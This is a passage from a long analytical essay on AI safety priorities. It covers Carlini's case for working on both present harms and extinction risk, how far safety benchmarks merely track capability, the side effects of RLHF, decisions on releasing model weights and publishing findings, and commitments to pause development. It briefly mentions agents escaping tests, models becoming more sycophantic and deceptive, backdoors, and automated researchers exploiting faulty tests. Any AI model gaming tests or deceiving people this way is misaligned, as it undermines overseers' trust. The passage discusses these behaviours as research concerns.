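| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some differences were bound to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only three effects in the table remained significant: both figures in the first row and the 0.18 in the second. People who read about extinction worried more about extinction and, if anything, slightly more about immediate harms too.

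The exception is the drop of 0.42, which is what the distraction argument predicts. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger third study. The figures for that study imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of 0.42 is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

This is good evidence about what people think just after reading the news. But participants can give every harm a 10, so their ratings don't show how a foundation would divide a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

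The evidence about institutions is thinner and mixed. Bender and Hanna complain that one of the nine US Senate forums on AI was entirely about extinction, but that is not a large share. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, also covered discrimination, privacy and the effects on workers. Nobody knows what these governments would have done if warnings about extinction had never become popular.

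*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal steps in the distraction argument. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and hype, and these distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the investment caused the fear. But the paper accepts that executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves instead.

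### Carlini's case for working on both

In a talk at the Conference on Language Models in October 2025, Carlini compared AI to a coal-fired power station with three groups of people outside. Some live nearby and protest about the soot they breathe. Others, mostly from further away, protest because burning coal will change the climate over the coming decades. The third group are counter-protesters who want their electricity and don't care what it does to anyone. Carlini thinks the first two groups are close allies, since both dangers can be real at once, and that they should argue together against people who push ahead regardless of the harm.

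The comparison works well as long as the protesters want the station to burn less coal. If the owner offers to put a filter on the chimney, the neighbours may be satisfied, although the filter does nothing for the climate. Something similar could happen with AI. A company that removes racial bias from its hiring software has solved a real problem, but has not made it any harder for an agent to escape from a test.

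Carlini accepts that if there were a fixed number of safety researchers, there would be a good argument to have about where to put them. He gives three reasons for not seeing the problem that way:

1. He isn't trying to move people from one kind of harm to another. He wants people who now make models more capable to work on safety instead.
2. Researchers are not interchangeable, so moving someone to a different problem may waste their skills.
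3. For now, progress against any one harm also helps, on balance, with the others.

### Where the new people would come from

Carlini skimmed the conference's papers and found that about 80% aimed to improve language models. About 20% had something to do with safety if he counted very generously, and about 10% otherwise. The proportions were similar the year before.

Suppose there were 100 papers and a tenth of the capability researchers switched to safety research. That would add 8 safety papers to the existing 10 or 20, an increase of 40% to 80%. Reassigning the existing safety researchers could not add that much work.

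A larger count also suggests that there are many people to recruit. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 6,442 (6.3%) were about AI safety or AI ethics, though the search will have missed some, and many of the other papers were not about making models more capable in any dangerous sense. The two fields were nearly equal in size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. So neither had crowded the other out of these conferences, though the count doesn't show which had more money.

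Carlini's first reason is weaker for someone whose budget is already fixed. A manager with ten safety posts to fill this year has to decide what those ten people will work on, even if many capability researchers might be persuaded to switch to safety later. But she can also ask whether an eleventh post should go to safety instead of a capability project, and inside an AI company that may be the more important question.

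Not everyone has the same duty to switch. A cryptographer once asked Carlini why he should give up his well-defined proofs to work on a problem he had not caused, and Carlini admits he had no great answer. But he told the language-model researchers that they did not have this excuse, because they had made the problem.

### Can researchers switch?

There is good evidence that changing fields puts researchers at a disadvantage. Hill, Yin and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers moved from their earlier work. The further they moved, the less impact their new work had. Hill, Yin and colleagues call this the "pivot penalty", and found it almost everywhere they looked.

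This supports Carlini's second reason but counts against his first, because a capability researcher who turns to safety is also changing fields. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing safety work close to what they already do. Someone who trains models to write code could start testing whether models can break into computers, and would already know most of what the job requires, but would probably be a poor choice to study how automation affects wages. Carlini says he won't write papers on the job market and hopes that people with training in economics will.

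The penalty for changing topics also matters less over longer periods. A student choosing a first topic has no earlier work to move away from, and a foundation can move its funding from one group to another without retraining anybody. A project's impact on other researchers is only a rough measure of how much harm it prevents. A mediocre paper on an urgent problem that few people work on may be worth more than an excellent one on a crowded topic.

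### Does work on one harm help with others?

Carlini defended his third reason more fully in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025), seven months before the talk. He places all the harms on one spectrum, from mistakes by today's models to the death of everyone, according to how capable a model would have to be to cause them. He thinks the extreme harms are less likely than the milder ones and would come later. If society has already set up rules and safeguards against the milder harms, it can extend them to the extreme ones. So he considers work on near-term risks one of the best ways to prevent the worst outcomes.

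The argument holds only if there is enough time between the first serious harms and the last. Carlini says it fails if AI goes from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, because nobody would have time to react. It also fails if people have plenty of time but don't use it, for instance because the courts are still deciding who is liable while the technology advances. He thinks the first scenario is unlikely but does not dismiss the second.

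*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) offers a different reason to work on present harms, which is that they could make other existential risks worse. This is close to Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk. The paper proposes ways this could happen but does not estimate how likely they are, so it is hard to use for setting a budget. Even if bias and misinformation do add to existential risk, working on that risk directly might reduce it more than working on bias and misinformation would.

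A more practical test is whether the two fields have problems in common. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences with 1,780 safety papers. They found several shared problems:

- Both fields want to know why a model gives a particular answer. Ethics researchers mainly want explanations that help people affected by a decision, and safety researchers want to monitor and control the model.
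- Both find that many tests of AI don't measure what they are supposed to measure.
- Both study models that fail when the data change, whether the result is unfair treatment or a general loss of reliability.
- Both try to learn what people value and get AI systems to respect it.
- Both work on malicious use, and on gaps in regulation and in what companies disclose about their data.

A better method for checking whether a test is valid would therefore help researchers studying either racial bias or hacking. The two fields hardly overlap on other topics. Only the ethics papers used terms for racial disparity, facial recognition or a person's right to challenge an automated decision, and only the safety papers used terms for catastrophic risks or hidden backdoors in models.

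The two fields make little use of what they share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used an AI model to sort the papers and classified 95.4% as not engaging with the other field in any depth. Of the remaining 163, they counted 72 that placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 that connected them, and 32 that mainly attacked the other side. They also checked 272 papers themselves, and their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, which is a weaker check than an independent second reading. The finding that most papers ignore the other field is more reliable than the exact counts in the three small groups.

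Roytburg and Miller found the same separation among researchers, with 83.1% of collaborations between people in the same field. They also found that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, so much of the contact would disappear if a few of the people who wrote them changed jobs. A funder who wanted work that helps with both kinds of harm could start by supporting the people who already do it.

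However, shared problems don't make the two groups political allies. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini proposes a coalition of sceptics, people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction, who would all agree that very capable AI could go very badly. Nathalie Maréchal, a technology-policy researcher who was a guest of Bender and Hanna, thinks such alliances are a mistake. Many people who fear extinction belong to effective altruism, a movement that has funded think tanks, fellowships and election campaigns. She argues that progressives should not trust it merely because it also opposes some technology companies. This is a reason to be careful about joint campaigns and who pays for them, but a good test of a model is still just as useful to both sides.

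### When remedies conflict

Carlini qualifies his third reason with "for now". His example of a future conflict is a rule requiring every computer chip to report its calculations to the government, so that nobody can secretly train a dangerous model. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might find this reasonable, but anyone else would see it as an enormous loss of privacy.

Smaller conflicts already exist. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups, and a mathematical proof that making a learning system both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. They recommend studying how safeguards affect one another and who is harmed when they conflict. Until those studies exist, a team that adds a safeguard against one harm should measure how it affects the others.

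The largest conflict is that limiting access to prevent misuse leaves power in fewer hands. Barak's essay on Windows on Theory describes two approaches, which he calls control and distribution. Control means restricting the best models to governments or trusted organisations, limiting what researchers publish, or banning the release of model weights. Distribution means giving many people access to strong AI and requiring governments and laboratories to reveal how they use it.

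Barak thinks both extremes would end badly. He wants narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. He also argues that restricted use is less safe than it looks, because a model inside a laboratory or an intelligence agency can fail without any outsider noticing. The attack on Hugging Face supports this point, since OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible. However, Barak works for a company that sells access to its models, so he has a commercial reason to prefer wide access.

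### Releasing the weights of a strong model

Suppose a company has trained a model about as capable as the best available and is considering whether to publish its weights. The following table shows how publishing them could affect four outcomes.

| Outcome | How it could get worse | How it could get better |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and fake intimate images | Criminals remove the safeguards and run the model privately, so nobody can close their accounts | Researchers study the model and improve methods of detection |
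| Biological attack | An attacker gets advice without a company seeing the questions | More scientists can work on vaccines and early warning |
| Seizure of power by a few | The people trying to seize power have the model too | Courts, journalists and opposition parties have a model that nobody can take away |
| Loss of control | People run agents without proper containment, and nobody can recall the copies | Many outsiders can look for hidden flaws |

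For fraud and fake images, publication probably does more harm than good. The harm is familiar, though, and police and banks can respond to it as it grows.

The biological case is more serious because one successful attack could be catastrophic. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model for an illegal purpose. He may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but he has a good reason not to if the company might detect him and expose the whole plan. Publishing the weights removes this deterrent. But Barak also expects openly available models to keep improving, so refusals only allow time to build other defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. If an equally capable model is already free to download, releasing another adds little danger.

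The argument for publishing model weights is strongest when the risk is a seizure of power. Sayash Kapoor and his co-authors, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, consider open weights "likely essential" as protection in case a company reverses its strategy. However, open weights reduce inequality in access to models but not in computing power. A local newspaper that downloads the weights can run perhaps a few copies, while a government can run millions.

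Releasing a model's weights could increase or decrease the risk of losing control of it. Outside researchers are more likely to find a hidden flaw if they can inspect the weights, but finding it does not remove it from copies that other people are already running.

The benefits of publishing a model's weights may well outweigh the harms if the model could not help much with a weapon. They probably don't if the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, because the damage could be enormous and the company could not undo the release. Carlini similarly supports open release only while models can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. A company that keeps the weights can reduce the danger of concentrated power by guaranteeing courts, legislators and journalists access to the model. This protects less than publication does, since a company or a government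 could break the guarantee.

### Two imagined futures

The best division of effort also depends on how capable AI will become, and how soon. Carlini asked his audience to imagine that he had seen the future. If he had seen language models stop making fundamental progress within about a year, he would advise against working on the more speculative risks, because the models of 2025 posed no existential threat and later ones would be much the same. If he had instead seen that within two years models could do anything a person can, including nursing, construction and prize-winning research, more work on the extreme risks would make sense.

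A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a planner could use this. Suppose a year of work on present harms prevents 10 units of harm in either future. A year of work on catastrophes prevents 40 units if progress is fast and none if it stops. If $p$ is the probability of fast progress, the work on catastrophes is better when

$$40p > 10$$

or when $p$ is above 25%. But better models could also make present harms worse, for example by making fraud easier. If work on present harms prevented 20 units in the fast future, the condition would be

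$$40p > 10(1-p) + 20p$$

and $p$ would have to be above one third. So an increase in capability is not automatically a reason to abandon present harms. The calculation also treats every year of work as equally productive. In practice the first few people on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the hundredth, which favours a mixture even when $p$ is well above or below the threshold.

In 2025 Carlini said that he didn't know which future was coming. His main evidence of progress came from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The best score had risen from 55% to 92% in about a year, which cut errors almost sixfold. He warned that questions written to test people may not show what a model can do.

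Bender and Hanna make the same kind of objection to more recent results. On SWE-bench, a programming test, the best score rose from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. Hanna doubts that the test reflects real work, and Bender points out that the answers could have been in the training data. Their objection is reasonable for that test, but it can't explain every result. Barak mentions an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The model could not have memorised the answer, because nobody had found one. Models can also complete much longer software tasks than they could in 2025.

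So the first of Carlini's futures did not happen. Progress could still stop, but models would already be far more capable than the ones he was talking about. The second future has not happened either, though its two years don't end until late 2027. The fastest gains have been in programming and mathematics, not in nursing or building houses.

An uneven future like this raises the priority of some catastrophes more than others. Cyberattacks and loss of control during automated AI research depend on the AI skills that have improved most, so they deserve a larger share of the effort than in 2025. Work on takeovers that depend on robots can wait longer. The speed of progress also weakens Carlini's argument that work on near-term harms is among the best protections against the worst ones, because there may be less time to extend the safeguards. Someone who already does good work on discrimination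 or fraud has little reason to leave it, given how hard it is to change fields. New money and recruits are easier to direct, and more of them should go to problems where waiting for the first serious harm would leave too little time to respond.

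## Choosing and publishing research that lowers risk more than it adds capability

After choosing a problem, a researcher has to choose a method, and many methods that make a model safer also make it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this side effect a *capabilities externality*. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in a decision, such as factory smoke that drifts over the next town.

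Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to avoid raising general capability where they can, because it can make a model either safer or more dangerous. For example, developers can make a model more truthful by improving its accuracy, its calibration (so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident), or its honesty. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on calibration and honesty, because accuracy is a capability.

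One suggestion is to judge a project by its *safety-capabilities ratio*. The researcher measures how much the method improves a safety score and how much it improves scores on general tasks, and looks for a large safety gain with little change on general tasks.

One objection is that some dangers appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers have to help build such models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many others are already advancing capabilities, and that safety researchers can study the resulting models. This is a good answer for a university group, but it doesn't help a leading laboratory much, because the laboratory is itself advancing capabilities.

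### A questionnaire for a research project

To make researchers think about side effects, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a 15-item questionnaire. Eight questions concern the project's long-term effect on risk, six concern the balance between safety and capability, and the last is for noting doubts. They filled it in for several papers, including *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), which they had written with others. That project labelled the actions in 25 text adventure games as morally good or bad and developed a way to make game-playing agents behave better. The following table summarises some of the answers.

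| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How could the work reduce existential risk? | It lets researchers measure whether agents behave morally, and adds an "artificial conscience" to them. |
| What does it affect indirectly? | Standards, testing requirements and safety culture. |
| When could it prevent a large loss of life? | When an AI that controls a safety-critical system would otherwise cause harm through ignorance of basic human values. |
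| Does it depend on human reliability? | People labelled the games, but the method doesn't rely on them once it is running. |
| Why does it improve safety more than capability? | The games largely overlap with an existing collection, so they add little new training material for capable agents. |
| How could it speed up capabilities? | To save time, the team changed a popular software library so that it could generate text from GPT-2 faster. |

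The last answer shows why the questionnaire is useful. It would be hard to guess that a project about morality in games had also made language models faster to run. The paper describes this effect as minor because other tools already offered similar speed-ups.

They were judging their own work, though, and other researchers can fill in the form without learning much. Hou and Green (2023) filled it in for *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, a paper on how the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world fit together. They answered that their framework could speed up AI only as any comprehensive model of society might, though bad actors could also use it. This is believable, but the paper contains no technical method that could have made a model more capable.

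Another question is whether a method conflicts with capability or profit, because a method that makes models perform worse may never be used outside research. For instance, training image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures makes them harder to fool, but it makes them more expensive to train and less accurate on ordinary pictures, so most companies don't do it. To be adopted, a safety method that doesn't benefit the product needs to add little expense or be required by law.

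### The ratio and the raw gain

Suppose that method A adds 20 points to a model's safety score and 2 to its capability score, while method B adds 30 and 15. B has the larger safety gain, but A's ratio of safety gain to capability gain is 10, and B's is 2.

Choosing between them requires a view on how much harm a point of capability does. If it takes $k$ points of safety to make up for one point of capability, the net benefits are

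$$A = 20 - 2k \qquad B = 30 - 15k$$

B is better when $k$ is below 10/13, or about 0.77, and A is better above that. B does more harm than good if $k$ is more than 2, and A does too if $k$ is more than 10. Someone who thinks capability mostly makes models safer has a negative $k$ and should choose B.

The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of a project. A method that adds 1 point of safety and 0.05 of capability has a ratio of 20, twice A's, but it barely improves safety. Ranking by ratio makes sense if the main limit is how much capability people are willing to add, because ten projects like A would add 200 points of safety for 20 of capability. The net benefit of each project matters more if the main limit is researchers' time.

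Sometimes neither number is enough to make the choice. If other laboratories would soon have produced 12 of B's 15 capability points anyway, B is responsible for only 3. Its ratio is then 10, the same as A's, and its net benefit is one and a half times as large as A's. The same reasoning applies to safety. If customers want B's safeguard so much that a competitor would have built it next month, B deserves little credit for its 30 safety points.

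What the points measure also matters. A two-point gain in designing viruses could be worse than a 15-point gain in translation. Raising a filter's block rate for dangerous questions from 65% to 85% may hardly slow an attacker who can keep rephrasing.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

All these calculations assume that the safety score measures safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, 2024) examined whether common safety tests measure how capable a model is rather than how safe it is.

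They started with 26 chat models and 12 capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. From these they calculated one capability score for each model:

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j\, b_{ij}$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the result of model $i$ on test $j$, adjusted so that all tests have the same average and spread. The weights $w_j$ come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of results that differs most between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then checked whether the safety tests ranked the models in the same order as this score. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. For every test in the table, a higher score means a safer model.

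| Test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Whether people can supervise models that know more than they do | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people write to get around safeguards | −31% |
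| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety tests they examined closely followed capability. One of these tests, GPQA, is the set of questions Carlini used as evidence of how fast capabilities were improving. A company could train a larger model, watch its scores on such tests rise and announce that it had made AI safer. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. It can happen without anyone lying, since colleagues may assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, and grant applicants have a reason to describe their work as safety research.

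The negative results are at least as important. The more capable models were more sycophantic and contained more information that could help with weapons, so waiting for better models would have made these problems worse.

The study's correlations show how a safety score tends to change as models improve, but not a particular method's externality, which is how much capability the method adds to a model. Teaching a model to admit ignorance, for instance, could raise its TruthfulQA score without making it more capable. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a limit. To work well, the fund would have to test each project's effect on capability directly, for example by comparing the same model with and without the new method.

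Later studies suggest the tests have other faults. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that tests meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models differently. One widely used test of bias, BBQ, includes a question about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. It asks who is strong, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

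A different fault turned up in R-Judge, where a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether they were unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated what a model would score if it answered "unsafe" every time. The headline score, F1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe cases the model catches. As 52.7% of the records are unsafe, the result is

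$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1 + 0.527} \approx 0.69$$

This beats five of the 21 real models they tested, all of which could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues also warn against small samples. They found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of safety in seven models, which looked like a strong trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 when they used 18 models.

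Researchers disagree about which tests measure capability and which measure alignment. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports almost no correlation (about 0.10) between models' capability and how readily they choose dangerous actions. It measures capability by a ranking based on users' votes for the better of two answers, but Ren and colleagues had treated an earlier version of that ranking as a test of alignment.

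### The dispute over human feedback

The most debated externality comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Researchers concerned about safety developed much of this method, and it helped turn language models into popular products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found that 31 of the 80 safety papers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 were about making better use of human feedback.

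In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023), one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defends his work on it between 2017 and 2020. He argues that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging what it does, perhaps with help from other AI systems. He says researchers had to get a basic version working before they could study the harder problems, such as what to do when people can't tell whether an answer is good. He also thinks RLHF mattered little for profits, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well. But he doesn't believe every improvement in RLHF is progress on alignment.

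In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly thanks to RLHF, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. This probably overstates RLHF's role, since ChatGPT also had a better underlying model and a free, simple website. But even the equivalent of $1 billion would be a large side effect for a safety project.

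Another participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* doubted that the safety researchers had made much difference, arguing that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have developed RLHF or something equally good without them. If so, the only harm from the safety researchers' work was that the method arrived sooner. But the benefit is limited in the same way, so Christiano's defenders can't count the whole benefit of RLHF and only a few months of its harm.

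People in 2017 could have predicted this kind of side effect, though not the $10 billion. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire didn't exist yet, but it includes whether the work helps models to be useful or to carry out clear instructions, and the answer was obviously yes. The early research may well have been worth doing, because work on the harder problems needed a starting point. That is a weaker reason for safety researchers to refine RLHF today, when companies will pay for improvements that make their products more helpful. Safety researchers' time is still better spent learning to supervise work that people can't judge.

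Successful alignment research always has some externalities. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), developers can't make full use of AI systems they can't control, so unsolved alignment problems may be holding capabilities back.

Better control of an AI also helps whoever is in charge of it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that some alignment methods could make it easier for malicious people to get an AI to do what they want, and *Position* (2026) warns that governments could use them for censorship. Neither paper calls for an end to alignment research. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of how someone could misuse the method. This assessment would be easy to add to the questionnaire.

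### Changing the order of inventions

If safety research inevitably speeds up some capabilities, researchers can still try to influence which technologies come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 under the name *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The order matters even if people eventually invent everything, because a society is safer if it learns to contain AI agents before they learn to break into power companies.

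Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea further in 2022 and described three kinds of technology worth speeding up. The first makes a dangerous technology safer, as a monitor does for an AI agent. The second protects society from it, as better vaccines would after a biological attack. The third replaces it with something less risky, such as a narrow model that predicts protein shapes instead of a general agent that can run a laboratory.

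Comparing a project's safety benefit with its effect on the speed of AI development requires a common unit. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that superintelligent AI would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it had arrived in 2022, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On these numbers, a project that brings superintelligence forward by a month adds about 0.08 percentage points of risk, so to lower risk overall it has to reduce it by more than that in some other way. McAleese calls the estimates very uncertain. Someone who thinks a year of preparation lowers the risk by five points would put the increase at about 0.4 points.

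A common objection is that nobody can predict which results will help whom, and good evidence supports it. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which safety test scores correlated with capability. For example, resistance to older attacks, such as typing errors and awkwardly reworded questions, and resistance to jailbreaks both count as robustness, but only the first mostly improved as models became more capable. Training on altered examples made image classifiers less accurate, but later researchers found that it could improve language models.

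A funder can do good overall even if she often picks the wrong project. If she chooses between two projects 100 times, picks the better one 60 times, and gains as much from a good choice as she loses from a bad one, her net gain equals the value of 20 good choices. Some choices are also easy, since stronger isolation for AI agents is much more likely to help with safety than a cheaper way to train them. The calculation fails if one mistake can do more harm than all the good choices do good, for instance by putting instructions for a weapon online. Predictions accurate enough for awarding grants may therefore not be accurate enough for deciding what to publish.

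### When AI does the safety research

By 2026 the problem had changed because AI agents were doing some of the safety research themselves. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

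This is better evidence than Anthropic's April experiment on weak supervisors because it covers ten problems instead of one and compares the agents with many more people. But each problem came with a way to measure it. An agent that tries hundreds of methods against a faulty test will probably find one that exploits the fault. People still have to decide what would count as success on problems that nobody can yet measure.

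OpenAI wants to make this way of working routine. Lehane describes its aim as using each generation of AI to make the next "safer, more aligned, and easier to control, not simply more capable". If a company already has capable agents, using them for safety research adds little capability, and leaving them idle would be a waste. But if it builds stronger agents in order to do safety research, their added capability counts against the plan, and the company will be tempted to use them for everything else as well.

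Automation may also speed up capability research more than safety research, even in a company that treats the two equally. Anthropic mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing according to which the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. If AI can do a share $a$ of the work and does it $m$ times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/m}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI can do 90% of capability research but only 60% of safety research, because people have to spend more time checking whether a safety result is real. If AI works ten times as fast as people, capability research becomes about 5.3 times as fast and safety research only 2.2 times. More agents wouldn't close the gap, because even if AI did its 60% instantly, safety research would be only 2.5 times as fast as before. Anthropic has already run into a similar limit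 in programming, where its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if AI progress is twice as fast, safety researchers also have only half as long to work with systems at any given level before stronger ones replace them. Faster research might make up for this, but the people who check the results don't work twice as fast.

A laboratory that wants automation to favour safety can hire more people to check safety results, or limit how much computing power its agents use for capability research. Lehane writes that if OpenAI can't meet certain safety requirements without slowing down capabilities, the requirements should come first. Outsiders could more easily judge whether a company keeps such a promise if it published how many hours its agents spent on each kind of work.

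### What to publish

Research helps other people only if they hear about it. If a laboratory discovers how to make agents less deceptive but keeps the method secret, other laboratories can't use it. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons why companies hold back safety research. Publishing it may help competitors or foreign governments, or show attackers how a safeguard works, and sometimes nobody wants to write the paper. Explaining how a network works inside is usually fairly harmless to publish, but a detailed description of a defence could help people defeat it.

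Whether to publish therefore depends on who gains, who could be harmed, and how soon someone else will find the same result. The table below applies these questions to three cases from 2026.

| Result | Who gains from disclosure | Who could be harmed | Who else might find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, published in July | Experts choosing new security standards | Hardly anyone, since no system in use was affected | Other cryptographers with strong models |
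| Further weaknesses in cryptography, restricted in December | People who have to repair or replace the affected methods | Anyone who relies on them | Other laboratories and governments |
| Evidence of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic, redacted in November | Governments and the public, who need to know how fast AI is improving | Anthropic, and everyone else if competitors speed up too | Competitors that automate their own research |

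The July case was the easiest. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most common cipher of its kind. Since HAWK was still a candidate, experts could reject or repair it before anyone depended on it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was just choosing replacements for its older methods.

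The December findings were harder to handle. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the American government about weaknesses that, they say, pose no immediate threat to the public. According to the New York Times, the National Security Agency asked them to pause their cryptography research. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

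Secrecy helps more when defenders can use the time it gains. Suppose a flaw takes six months to repair and attackers would discover it on their own in a year. If the researchers warn the defenders privately, the repair is ready in time, but if they publish at once, attackers have six months to exploit the flaw. If attackers would find the flaw in two months anyway, a private warning still reduces the dangerous period from six months to four. Private warnings work well for a flaw in one company's product, but much less well for an encryption method on billions of devices, because it is hard to warn everyone who has to replace it without also warning the attackers.

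Secrecy also makes results harder to check, though some can still be verified. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, is easy to verify because anyone with the code can see whether it forges signatures. A company could even keep the code secret and prove that the attack works by forging a signature on a message chosen by an outsider. A more subtle result, such as the one on AES, may need a computer-checked proof, and experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

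The details that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment, a safety report, could help other developers build more capable AI faster. That is a legitimate reason to withhold them, but the details are also trade secrets, so Anthropic had a commercial reason too. Outsiders can't tell which reason was decisive.

Letting an independent reviewer see the evidence solves part of the problem. For an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal tests and a staff survey that the public couldn't see, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether leaving them out was appropriate. But METR was free to disagree with the company, and METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion,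 partly because the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Readers still have to trust the reviewer, who needs the company's permission for future access. It helps to separate a result from the instructions for reproducing it. METR could publish its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A government can use that estimate, but a competitor learns little from it about how to achieve the same improvement. Similarly, a safety team can often publish how often a safeguard fails and give the details of the attack only to people who can repair the safeguard.

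## Setting conditions in advance for slowing or stopping

Even a team that chooses its research well can end up with a model too dangerous for its safeguards. Somebody then has to decide whether to slow down or stop, usually when it is hard to think clearly because the company has spent the money, customers are waiting, and a competitor may release something similar next week. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

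Under this kind of pressure, people are more likely to decide that the test was too strict, or that a result just over the limit is close enough, than to knowingly ignore a danger. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a specified measure if a specified capability or danger appears. It is easier to set the limit honestly before anyone knows which product will exceed it. If the company later changes the limit, outsiders can at least see that it did.

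Staff also know from a commitment what they will need to build. Anthropic had promised stronger protection against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. In its announcement of a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says this promise motivated it to develop more accurate classifiers, which are programs that check questions and answers and block the dangerous ones.

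### A commitment written out in full

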